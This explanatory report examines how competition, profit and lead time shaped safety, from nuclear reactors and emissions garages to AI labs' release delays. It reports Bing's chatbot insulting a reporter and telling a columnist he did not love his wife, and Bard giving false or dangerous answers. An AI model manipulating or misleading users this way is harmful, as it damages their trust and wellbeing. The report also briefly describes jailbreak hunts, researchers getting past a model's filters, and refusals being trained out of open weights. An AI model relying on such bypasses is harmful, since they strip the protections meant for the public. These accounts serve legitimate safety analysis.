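Exposure to the market doesn't always make a company less careful. Starting in the late 1990s, independent power producers bought about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors from utilities whose prices the government regulated. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold with how it changed over the same years at those that were not. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors produced more electricity. In an article for a wider audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman (2014) concluded more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

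Hausman's explanation is that managers in a competitive market have their own reasons to avoid safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, and nothing while it is shut down. A utility whose regulator sets prices to cover its costs has less to lose from a shutdown.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai challenged the result. They studied unplanned emergency shutdowns, correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such studies. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and was statistically insignificant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). A finding that depends on two years is weak evidence that deregulation made reactors safer. But neither side found the increase in danger that one would expect if market pressure always reduced safety.

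Rivalry had a worse effect on vehicle testing. In New York State, private garages check cars' emissions for a fee that the state fixes. Failing a car makes its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth far more than the fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages and other testing sites between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for its make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. The average pass rate was 93%, so each rival led garages to pass slightly more than 1% of the cars they would otherwise have failed. The first rival probably had about three times that effect.

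Other patterns in the data suggest that garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars by cheating, not because the cars were cleaner. Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Mechanics could manipulate the test more easily on cars from before the 2001 model year, and only those cars passed more often where rivals were close. Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch garages, got no extra leniency. Still, garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they have not proved cause and effect.

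Carmakers may behave the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study in which manufacturers cheated more on emissions when competition was fiercer. The researchers measured competition by the carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose from.

A nuclear reactor's owner loses income as soon as something goes wrong, but a garage that passes a polluting car in an emissions test pleases its customer while other people breathe the exhaust. Competition is therefore most likely to reduce safety where customers prefer the less safe service.

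### When someone else may finish first

Scientists, unlike power producers and garages, race to finish, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field keeps its results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores let Hill and Stein measure the quality of a team's work separately from the importance of the protein.

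They analysed 20,434 protein structures. For each one, they used facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result, which they called its potential. Among structures from ordinary laboratories, they compared those at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to attract a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

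Allowing for proteins' size and complexity, in case promising ones are harder to solve, reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also examined about 4,200 structures from structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to fear a rival. The quality of their work fell much less as potential rose. If competition explains the whole difference, it shortened work on the most promising proteins by over four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The main weakness of this estimate is its assumption that promising proteins are no harder for one kind of team than for the other.

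Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. Some were told that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was very unlikely. The scientists with a rival expected to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 for those without one. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list of six precautions. The drop was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment or running extra ones. Only about a tenth of the scientists contacted completed the survey, and people may not act as they say they would. But a similar survey of more than 8,000 researchers in other fields had broadly similar results.

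The scientists cut their time by a third but dropped few of their checks. They may have planned to work faster or to attempt less. A lab that brings a release forward by several months might also cut many other things before it cuts safety tests, so the number of months saved is a poor measure of how much safety is lost.

Scientists rush to publish even though coming second isn't ruinous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams who lost a race to be first were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although the winners received more attention. In Armstrong's race model, this corresponds to an enmity well below 1. Scientists also can't see how far their rivals have got, so a team that is ahead doesn't know it can slow down.

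Other teams later produced better structures of the same proteins, eventually closing about three quarters of the gap in quality. These teams usually had to grow new crystals and start again. Using a figure of roughly $120,000 a structure, Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, depending on which new structures they count as repairs.

### The effect of being poor and the effect of being chased

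Competition can lower a company's profit, so a link between low profit and accidents could be an effect of rivalry. Rose's data help separate the two. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, which exposed them to much more competition, but Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards when holding profit constant. Lack of money therefore seems to have mattered more than rivalry for airline safety.

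Cohn and Wardlaw studied changes in cash that affected a firm's finances without necessarily bringing any competitor closer. In their experiment, Hill and Stein told scientists about a rival but did not change their funding. Care declined in both cases, so financial pressure and rivalry can apparently each do harm without the other.

It is harder to say whether money can make up for having a rival close behind. The ideal study would compare rich and poor firms, some with close rivals and some without. The closest evidence comes from new garages in New York. About 40% of them closed within a year, so many probably had little financial slack. With no rivals nearby, new garages passed cars 0.96 percentage points less often than established ones. But each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. On these figures, a new garage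 passed cars more often than an established one with the same number of rivals only if each had at least five.

Weak firms were therefore not careless in general, but they reacted about four times as strongly to competition. If that held for AI labs, Dogwood, the hypothetical lab with neither slack nor lead, would cut more corners under pressure than the wealthy Birch, but Birch would still cut some. (A new garage differs from an old one in more than money, so this is only a hint.)

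In these fields, a surplus and a lack of close rivals seem to help safety, but none of these studies supports the claim that either is necessary. Rose estimates that an airline with a margin 20 points lower than another's would have about 21% more accidents. That is a serious difference, but it doesn't mean that unprofitable airlines gave up on safety. The scientists who imagined a rival still planned to spend 11 months on their project.

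### What could carry over to AI labs

Hill and Stein expect races to lower quality in other fields where losing hurts and extra time steadily improves the work. AI labs meet the first condition. They meet the second for routine work before a release, such as testing a model and repairing its misuse filters. But an unsolved research problem in AI safety may depend on a breakthrough, and a few more months might achieve nothing. Unlike structural biologists, AI labs can limit the damage by updating a model that runs on their own servers without building it again, though an update can't undo harm that has already happened.

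The garage findings are particularly relevant to misuse filters, because some customers would prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, and other people bear most of the harm if it helps a criminal. But New York's garages couldn't compete on the price of a test, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer. AI labs also compete on price and capability, so the pressure to loosen their filters should be weaker. New York's experience also suggests that modest enforcement isn't enough. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences, yet garages with close rivals remained more lenient.

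Hausman's result depends on a reactor losing revenue when it has a safety problem, which mostly doesn't happen with AI models. A model that helps someone write malicious code keeps earning money unless a court, a regulator or the lab's customers step in. Labs might have the same incentive to prevent faults that customers notice themselves, such as a model deleting their files.

The airline and workplace studies are about continuing expenses, such as maintenance and training. The closest equivalent at a lab is the budget for security and monitoring staff, not a decision to delay a finished model for three months. Airlines also have accidents often enough for passengers, employees and insurers to notice which companies are careless and penalise them. A lab with inadequate precautions may see nothing go wrong for years, and insurers have no data on how often AI systems cause catastrophes. Low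 profits could therefore do more damage to safety at a lab than at an airline, because labs face so little of this pressure to be careful.

Rose suggests two main reasons why profit made no clear difference to safety at the largest airlines: the Federal Aviation Administration may have supervised them more closely, or they may have found it easier to raise money. If closer supervision explains it, even the biggest AI labs could react to a bad year as the small airlines did, since no regulator inspects them as closely. If easier access to money explains it, a lab with Anthropic's reserves should be able to keep up its safety spending through a bad year, while one that struggles to raise its next $20 billion might not.

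## Google and Microsoft after the release of ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google and Microsoft were two of the most profitable companies in the world. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of $60 billion that year and ended it with $114 billion in cash and securities (Alphabet, 2023). It also spent $59 billion buying back its own shares, which companies usually do with money they don't need for anything else. Microsoft made a net profit of $72.7 billion in the year to June 2022, according to its *Form 8-K* (2022).

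Profit slack is not enough to make a company patient. Google and Microsoft both had plenty of it, yet each had its own chatbot in public use within 16 weeks of ChatGPT's release.

### Google's reasons for waiting

Google had built a chatbot called Meena by January 2020. It scored 79% on a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86% for people. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explained in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google would not release even a research demo for the time being because of problems with safety and bias.

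A later chatbot, LaMDA, became famous in 2022 when a Google engineer claimed that it was sentient. Google announced its AI Test Kitchen app that May, and in late August it began letting small groups of the public try a version of LaMDA there. In an April 2026 interview that PPC Land reported, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recalled that the internal version was "a lot more toxic". He thought Google had perhaps set a higher bar for quality than others did.

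Google had commercial reasons to wait as well. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advert, as Grant and Metz pointed out in the *New York Times* in December 2022. A chatbot that produced falsehoods or hate speech could also turn people against the brand. In October 2025, Pichai told a conference that Google had faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

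### From the "code red" to Bard

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other teams to work on new AI products. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, summoned four employees on a Friday shortly before Christmas and disrupted their weekend. In January, Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. Employees at Meta were also asking for faster approvals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

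Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft launched a preview of its search engine Bing with a chatbot built in (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that the company had made Google "dance" (Bove, 2023).

In 2023, Reuters noticed that a Google advertisement showed its chatbot Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day, equal to 20 months of profit at the company's 2022 rate, according to The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023). A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with outside testers.

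The fall in Alphabet's share price may have been partly a reaction to haste, since one analyst blamed the mistake on a rushed announcement. But investors were also worried that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, and the obvious way to address that was to move faster.

In long conversations with testers, Microsoft's Bing chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, called these "a handful of examples" among a million testers and said the company did not regret the launch because laboratory testing can find only some problems. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said this was not a responsible way to release such a product (GBH, 2023).

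On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing chat users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). The limits inconvenienced few people, since only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 messages or more, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. Bing was already running on GPT-4, as Microsoft (2023) disclosed in a document on responsible AI. OpenAI did not release that model until 14 March, after months of testing.

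Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

### What the reviewers wanted

Most of the public evidence about the companies' internal reviews comes from two news reports published in April 2023. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by Communications Today, draws on 15 current and former employees and on internal documents. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal, draws on 18 current and former Google workers. Some people may have talked to both news organizations, so the two accounts aren't necessarily independent.

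Google scored new products on their readiness for release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, told her staff that they might have to compromise. Child safety still required a score of 100%, but on "fairness", meaning reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent". One employee who tried Bard before its release reported that anyone following its instructions for landing a plane would often have crashed. Nearly 7,000 people saw an employee's message asking the company not to launch Bard.

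In March, two members of Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. According to people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks, that senior leaders had made the decision, and that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an "experiment" should go ahead. The two accounts differ on how serious the risks looked, but in both, the reviewers had no power to stop the launch.

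Some Google employees disagreed with the reviewers and thought that the company had done enough testing and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. According to CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, a few people left Google because they found the rollout too fast, and others because they found it too slow.

At Microsoft, ethicists and other employees had warned in the spring of 2022 that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some of the company's ethics experts asked what data OpenAI had used to train its systems and got no answer. Microsoft broke up one of its largest ethics teams in October 2022 and laid off the remaining members in mid-March 2023. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people did have access to the training data and that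 hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued for speed in an email that March. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that its head start is sometimes only weeks.

### Why an incumbent waits and then hurries

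The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because the new product takes sales from the monopolist's existing one. Economists call this the replacement effect. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist also has a reason to act first. Competition usually lowers the two firms' combined profit, so the monopolist loses more when a newcomer enters than the newcomer gains. The monopolist will therefore pay more than the newcomer would to get the invention first.

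A hypothetical search company shows how both arguments can apply to the same product:

| Who sells a chatbot | Search company's yearly profit | Rival's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $60 billion | $0 |
| Only the search company | $62 billion | $0 |
| Only the rival | $45 billion | $10 billion |
| Both | $52 billion | $6 billion |

If no rival is likely to enter, a chatbot adds only $2 billion to the search company's profit, because most of the chatbot's users would otherwise have clicked on adverts. A newcomer would gain $10 billion from launching one. But if the search company knows that a rival will enter unless it launches first, it earns $62 billion by launching and $45 billion by waiting. Launching first is then worth $17 billion to the search company, which is more than the rival would gain by entering.

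Google was too late to keep OpenAI out, so its position was closer to the last two rows. Launching second is still worth $7 billion a year to the search company, because the rival is already taking many of the searches that the company's own chatbot would have displaced. Suppose launching a year early would do $5 billion of expected damage to the company's reputation. The company should wait if the launch is worth $2 billion and go ahead if it is worth $7 billion, even though the chatbot has the same flaws in both cases.

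Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the highest bidder is certain to get the invention. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when success is uncertain and the new product would largely replace the old one, the incumbent invests less than its challenger. Her model may better describe the years before 2022, when nobody knew whether people wanted a general chatbot.

The size of the search business affects the choice, although cash in the bank again does not. If every figure in the table doubled, launching second would be worth $14 billion. Profit can therefore make a company less willing to wait if it comes from the product the rival threatens, although a bigger brand also has more to lose from a scandal. Birch, the hypothetical lab owned by a rich advertising company, might get less time from its parent if rival models were drawing people away from the adverts.

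Google seems to have reacted to the threat from chatbots rather than to competition in general. Its share of American search advertising had been shrinking, from 67% in 2016 to a forecast 54% in 2023, as Amazon and others grew. According to The Economist's *Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?*, none of those competitors threatened Google's existence, but a chatbot that answers questions directly could. By April 2023, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices.

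Microsoft was the challenger in search, so it had few sales to displace. Nadella had decided in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that OpenAI's technology was ready, and pushed every product team to adopt it, so Microsoft was not responding to ChatGPT. It gained little in search from the rush. Testifying in an antitrust case in October 2023, Nadella described his early hopes as the "exuberance" of someone with about 3% of the market who might reach 3.5%, as Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Testifies in U.S. v. Google* reports. A few weeks' head start mattered much less to Bing than Schillace had assumed in his email.

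### Did the rival or the public change Google's mind?

Google had plenty of money both before and after ChatGPT's release. The main change was that a competitor now had a popular product. This case comes closer than most to separating the effect of profit slack from that of lead time, and it suggests that Google had been patient more because it lacked a rival than because it was profitable.

The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet's profit fell by 21% in 2022, and in January 2023 it announced about 12,000 job cuts. The cuts affected at least three people who worked on responsible AI. Alphabet could have afforded to keep these employees, since it spent $59 billion on its own shares.

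Google also learned from ChatGPT's release that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made things up. If Google had been waiting mainly to protect its reputation, it now had less to fear. Pichai said in October 2025 that he was excited by the release because he "knew the window had shifted", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's failings if the company called it an experiment.

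Google's treatment of its own researchers is consistent with the view that it was cautious to protect its reputation. In 2020 it stopped Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper on the risks of large language models, and in 2022 it refused to let another researcher publish a critical paper. Both decisions protected the company from embarrassment and did nothing to make its models safer. Concern for its reputation also kept Meena and LaMDA from the public, so the motive may not have mattered much while it lasted. But it made Google's caution fragile, because a careless rival can weaken that kind of caution by showing what the public will tolerate, even if it takes no customers.

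It is also unclear how much sooner Google launched its chatbot because of the rush. Pichai said that Google would probably have launched it a few months later even without ChatGPT. If he is right, the rush cut out a few months of testing, during which Google might have fixed some of Bard's faults.

The harm that became public was mostly embarrassing: a wrong fact about a telescope, insults to journalists, and five nonexistent books that Bard recommended to CBS. Microsoft brought the worst of Bing's behaviour under control ten days after the launch. With stakes this low, it may have been reasonable to release early and correct mistakes, and the same companies might be more careful with a model that could help someone build a weapon. But Google released Bard before it could know that the visible harm would be small, and after an employee who tested it had warned that its answers about scuba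 diving could lead to serious injury or death.

### Launches since 2023

The pressure on Google continued after Bard. In December 2024, Pichai told employees that they needed to "move faster as a company" (Ma, 2024, *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and ‘stay scrappy’*). Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit that year.

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental" and had already tested the model for safety. Google published a card about three weeks later, and several outside experts criticised it for giving too little detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety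 commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. The late card meant that outsiders could not check Google's tests while people were using the model, though it doesn't prove that Google skipped any.

Loss-making companies also released models without safety reports. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI did so with Grok 4 in July. Anthropic, which was also losing money, published a report of about 120 pages on the day it released Claude Opus 4 in May. Profit was therefore a poor predictor of which companies documented their models on time.

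Google did better in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities. In autumn 2026, it gave selected partners access to Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before releasing it to the public, though a staged release can serve marketing as well as safety.

Microsoft's delay of Recall is a clearer counterexample. Recall, announced in May 2024, is a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that AI can search them. Security researchers showed that an intruder could easily steal the stored data. Microsoft postponed the feature days before its planned release in June, rebuilt its security and did not release it widely until April 2025. No competitor was about to take Windows customers with a similar feature, so Microsoft had both money and time. It also faced a public outcry, and might not have waited without one.

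Regulators can make a rich company wait even when it has no lead. Google had to postpone Bard's launch in Europe in June 2023 because regulators were concerned about privacy, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Google's profits can't quickly buy it a lead that would make delaying a release easier. In the April 2026 interview, Pichai confirmed that the company planned to invest between $175 billion and $185 billion that year, about six times what it once spent. Google was still short of computing power, partly because manufacturers could not make enough memory chips. Every lab faces much the same shortages, which Pichai acknowledged limit how far ahead any of them can get.

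## Releases held back for safety, and the lead each developer had

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai have all held back a finished model and given safety as the reason. The delays lasted from two weeks to almost nine months, and most included some ordinary testing.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. Before the full release, OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, and four outside research organisations studied the model and its possible misuse. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

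OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so the delay lost it no sales. It had begun the year as a non-profit, and in July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. OpenAI's lead lasted about six months. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published a replica of the full model, which they had trained using roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI still withheld its version for another two and a half months.

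GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. More than 50 outside experts tested it. In OpenAI's own tests, the final model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content. In the system card, its safety document for the model, OpenAI gives the danger of a race between labs as one reason for the long wait. Forecasters whom OpenAI consulted predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race more, but OpenAI did not wait longer.

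OpenAI reportedly lost about $540 million in 2022, though Microsoft was paying for much of its work. Its lead turned out to be long, since no competitor announced a model as good as GPT-4 until December 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4's release. The delay was only partial, because Microsoft's Bing had already been running on GPT-4 for five weeks when OpenAI released it.

### The first Claude

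Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but did not release it publicly until March 2023. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, put the delay at "roughly six months" in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said Anthropic was unsure how safe such a new technology was and did not want to start a race. He later estimated on a podcast that "the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

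Anthropic had almost no revenue at the time, but it had raised $580 million in April 2022. Unlike Cedar, the hypothetical lab with ten weeks of cash, it was not short of money.

Anthropic's lead is harder to judge. No other company was offering the public a comparable chatbot, so Anthropic was ahead in the market. But OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, which was stronger than the first Claude, so Anthropic was probably behind in technology without knowing it.

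Although Anthropic held Claude back, a rumour that it was building a chatbot helped persuade OpenAI to launch ChatGPT, according to *The Atlantic*. An unreleased model can therefore start a race if rivals hear about it. Still, if Anthropic had released Claude in the early autumn, Google and Microsoft might have started rushing two or three months sooner, which is roughly the gain Amodei describes.

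### OpenAI's open-weight model

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 days before its planned release. The delay was for more safety tests, because nobody can take weights back once they are public. The model came out on 5 August as gpt-oss, about three weeks late. OpenAI had already postponed it once in June, but Altman mentioned an unexpected research result then rather than safety.

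To test what a criminal could do with the weights, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. This version stayed below the level that OpenAI's policy classes as high risk.

OpenAI trailed Chinese developers in open-weight models, and Moonshot published its Kimi K2 on the same day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI was losing money, but it had announced a $40 billion funding round in March. Because customers could download gpt-oss for free, the revenue gain g in the earlier formula for the cost of a delay was close to zero, so even a company with no money to spare could have waited.

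### Claude Mythos

Delaying Claude Mythos Preview cost Anthropic much more. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had its first models of this class in February 2026, according to an October post by Amodei reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations that build or defend important software. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. By June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

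Everyone else had to wait until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new filters. When a filter flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distill the model, an older, weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic had spent the intervening months on those filters. In the final month it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders seeking rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

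On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such a model. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. The filters may have improved quickly, but Anthropic also chose to make them overly broad so that it could release the model sooner.

### How much of its lead Anthropic gave up

Amodei wrote of the Mythos delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He gave no figure, but OpenAI's releases allow a rough check. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. Security expert Bruce Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that anyone could use GPT-5.5 by 13 May.

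If Anthropic had sold Mythos as soon as it existed, it might have had the only model of its kind on the market for up to three months. Instead, Fable 5 arrived about four weeks after Schneier's post. Three months is an upper limit, because even a careless lab needs time to prepare a release, and the comparison covers only hacking.

The main thing Anthropic gave up was a lead in the market. It could keep using Mythos in its own research, so it may have kept its technical lead. It also wasn't short of money, since it made its first operating profit in the quarter when Glasswing began. The partners could pay for the model once their free credits ran out, so Anthropic did not give up all the revenue.

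The government then imposed a second delay. On 12 June, three days after the release, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it trained a stricter filter. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Because this delay was compulsory, it didn't depend on Anthropic's money or lead.

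### What defenders did with the head start

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

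Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, which contained 6,202 serious flaws by Mythos's estimate. Experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

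In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed. Anthropic later claimed 421 fixes, but the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public records after five months and found they did not add up to that number. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

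The counts probably miss some repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers also had only nine weeks between the start of Glasswing and the release of Fable 5. Anthropic normally gives developers 90 days before it makes a flaw public, so a maintainer who learned of a flaw on the first day could still have been within the deadline at the release.

Defenders kept their head start after Fable 5's release because its filters kept the hacking skills from the public. The head start lasted until criminals could get similar skills without an effective filter. Anthropic said in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Z.ai published that model's weights on 28 August, so the head start may have lasted about 20 weeks from the launch of Glasswing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have shortened it only if attackers could get past its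 safeguards.

A longer delay would have helped those who could use the time to repair flaws. Companies patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, because they were repairing their own code. Volunteer maintainers were short of people, so a longer delay would have allowed only as many repairs as they had hours for.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company said it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Two weeks is enough to train a model to refuse more requests, but that training gives less protection than it would at Anthropic, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

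Z.ai was behind Anthropic, which had had models of comparable skill since February, and Fable 5 was on sale throughout Z.ai's delay. Z.ai was also unprofitable, losing 2.07 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). But its sales were growing extremely fast, and in August they were running at $1.6 billion a year.

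The delay probably cost Z.ai little. Its online platform, where developers pay to use its models, brought in 86.5% of its revenue, and withholding the weights does not interrupt that business. Withholding them might even help, since customers can't yet run the model on their own machines. Z.ai's chairman, Liu Debing, also told investors that rivals soon match any lead on a single benchmark and that low cost matters more, as 吕 (2026) reported in *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*. A company that competes on price has less reason to worry about a two-week delay.

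### Leaders that hurried

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT is the clearest case of a leader that rushed. In November 2022, it already had GPT-4 and, as it turned out, a long lead. Yet its executives gave staff about two weeks to release a chatbot, partly because some of them worried that a rival would release one first, the *New York Times* reported in February 2023. OpenAI used an older model that it had already studied, which was less reckless than releasing GPT-4 would have been. But the release began the race that OpenAI later cited as a reason for testing GPT-4 for so long.

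OpenAI was ahead again in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. DeepSeek took about four months to overtake it with R1. METR had only about two weeks to test o1-preview before the launch, and could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. OpenAI had tested the model itself for longer, but with a lead of several months, it could have given outside testers a few more weeks.

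GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a less clear case. Employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date. The company denied cutting corners. Outside testing had begun well before that week, so the rush mainly affected the final checks. OpenAI's lead was small by then, because Anthropic and Google had models of similar ability. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

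### Was a profit or a lead necessary?

The last two rows of the table are the clearest cases of a leader that hurried.

| Model | Wait | Position at the time | Finances | Rivals during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Almost 9 months | About 6 months ahead | No product to sell; $1 billion from Microsoft midway | Outsiders published a copy |
| GPT-4 (2022–23) | About 7 months | Almost 9 months ahead at release | Losing money, with Microsoft's backing | Google hurried to build Bard |
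| First Claude (2022–23) | About 6 months | Ahead in the market, probably behind in technology | Almost no revenue; $580 million raised | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| gpt-oss (2025) | About 3 weeks | Behind in open-weight models | Losing money; $40 billion round announced | Moonshot published Kimi K2 |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | About 4 months | Several months ahead, by Amodei's account | First operating profit | OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 |
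| GLM-5.3 (2026) | 2 weeks | About 6 months behind in hacking | Lost 2.07 billion yuan in half a year | Fable 5 was already on sale |
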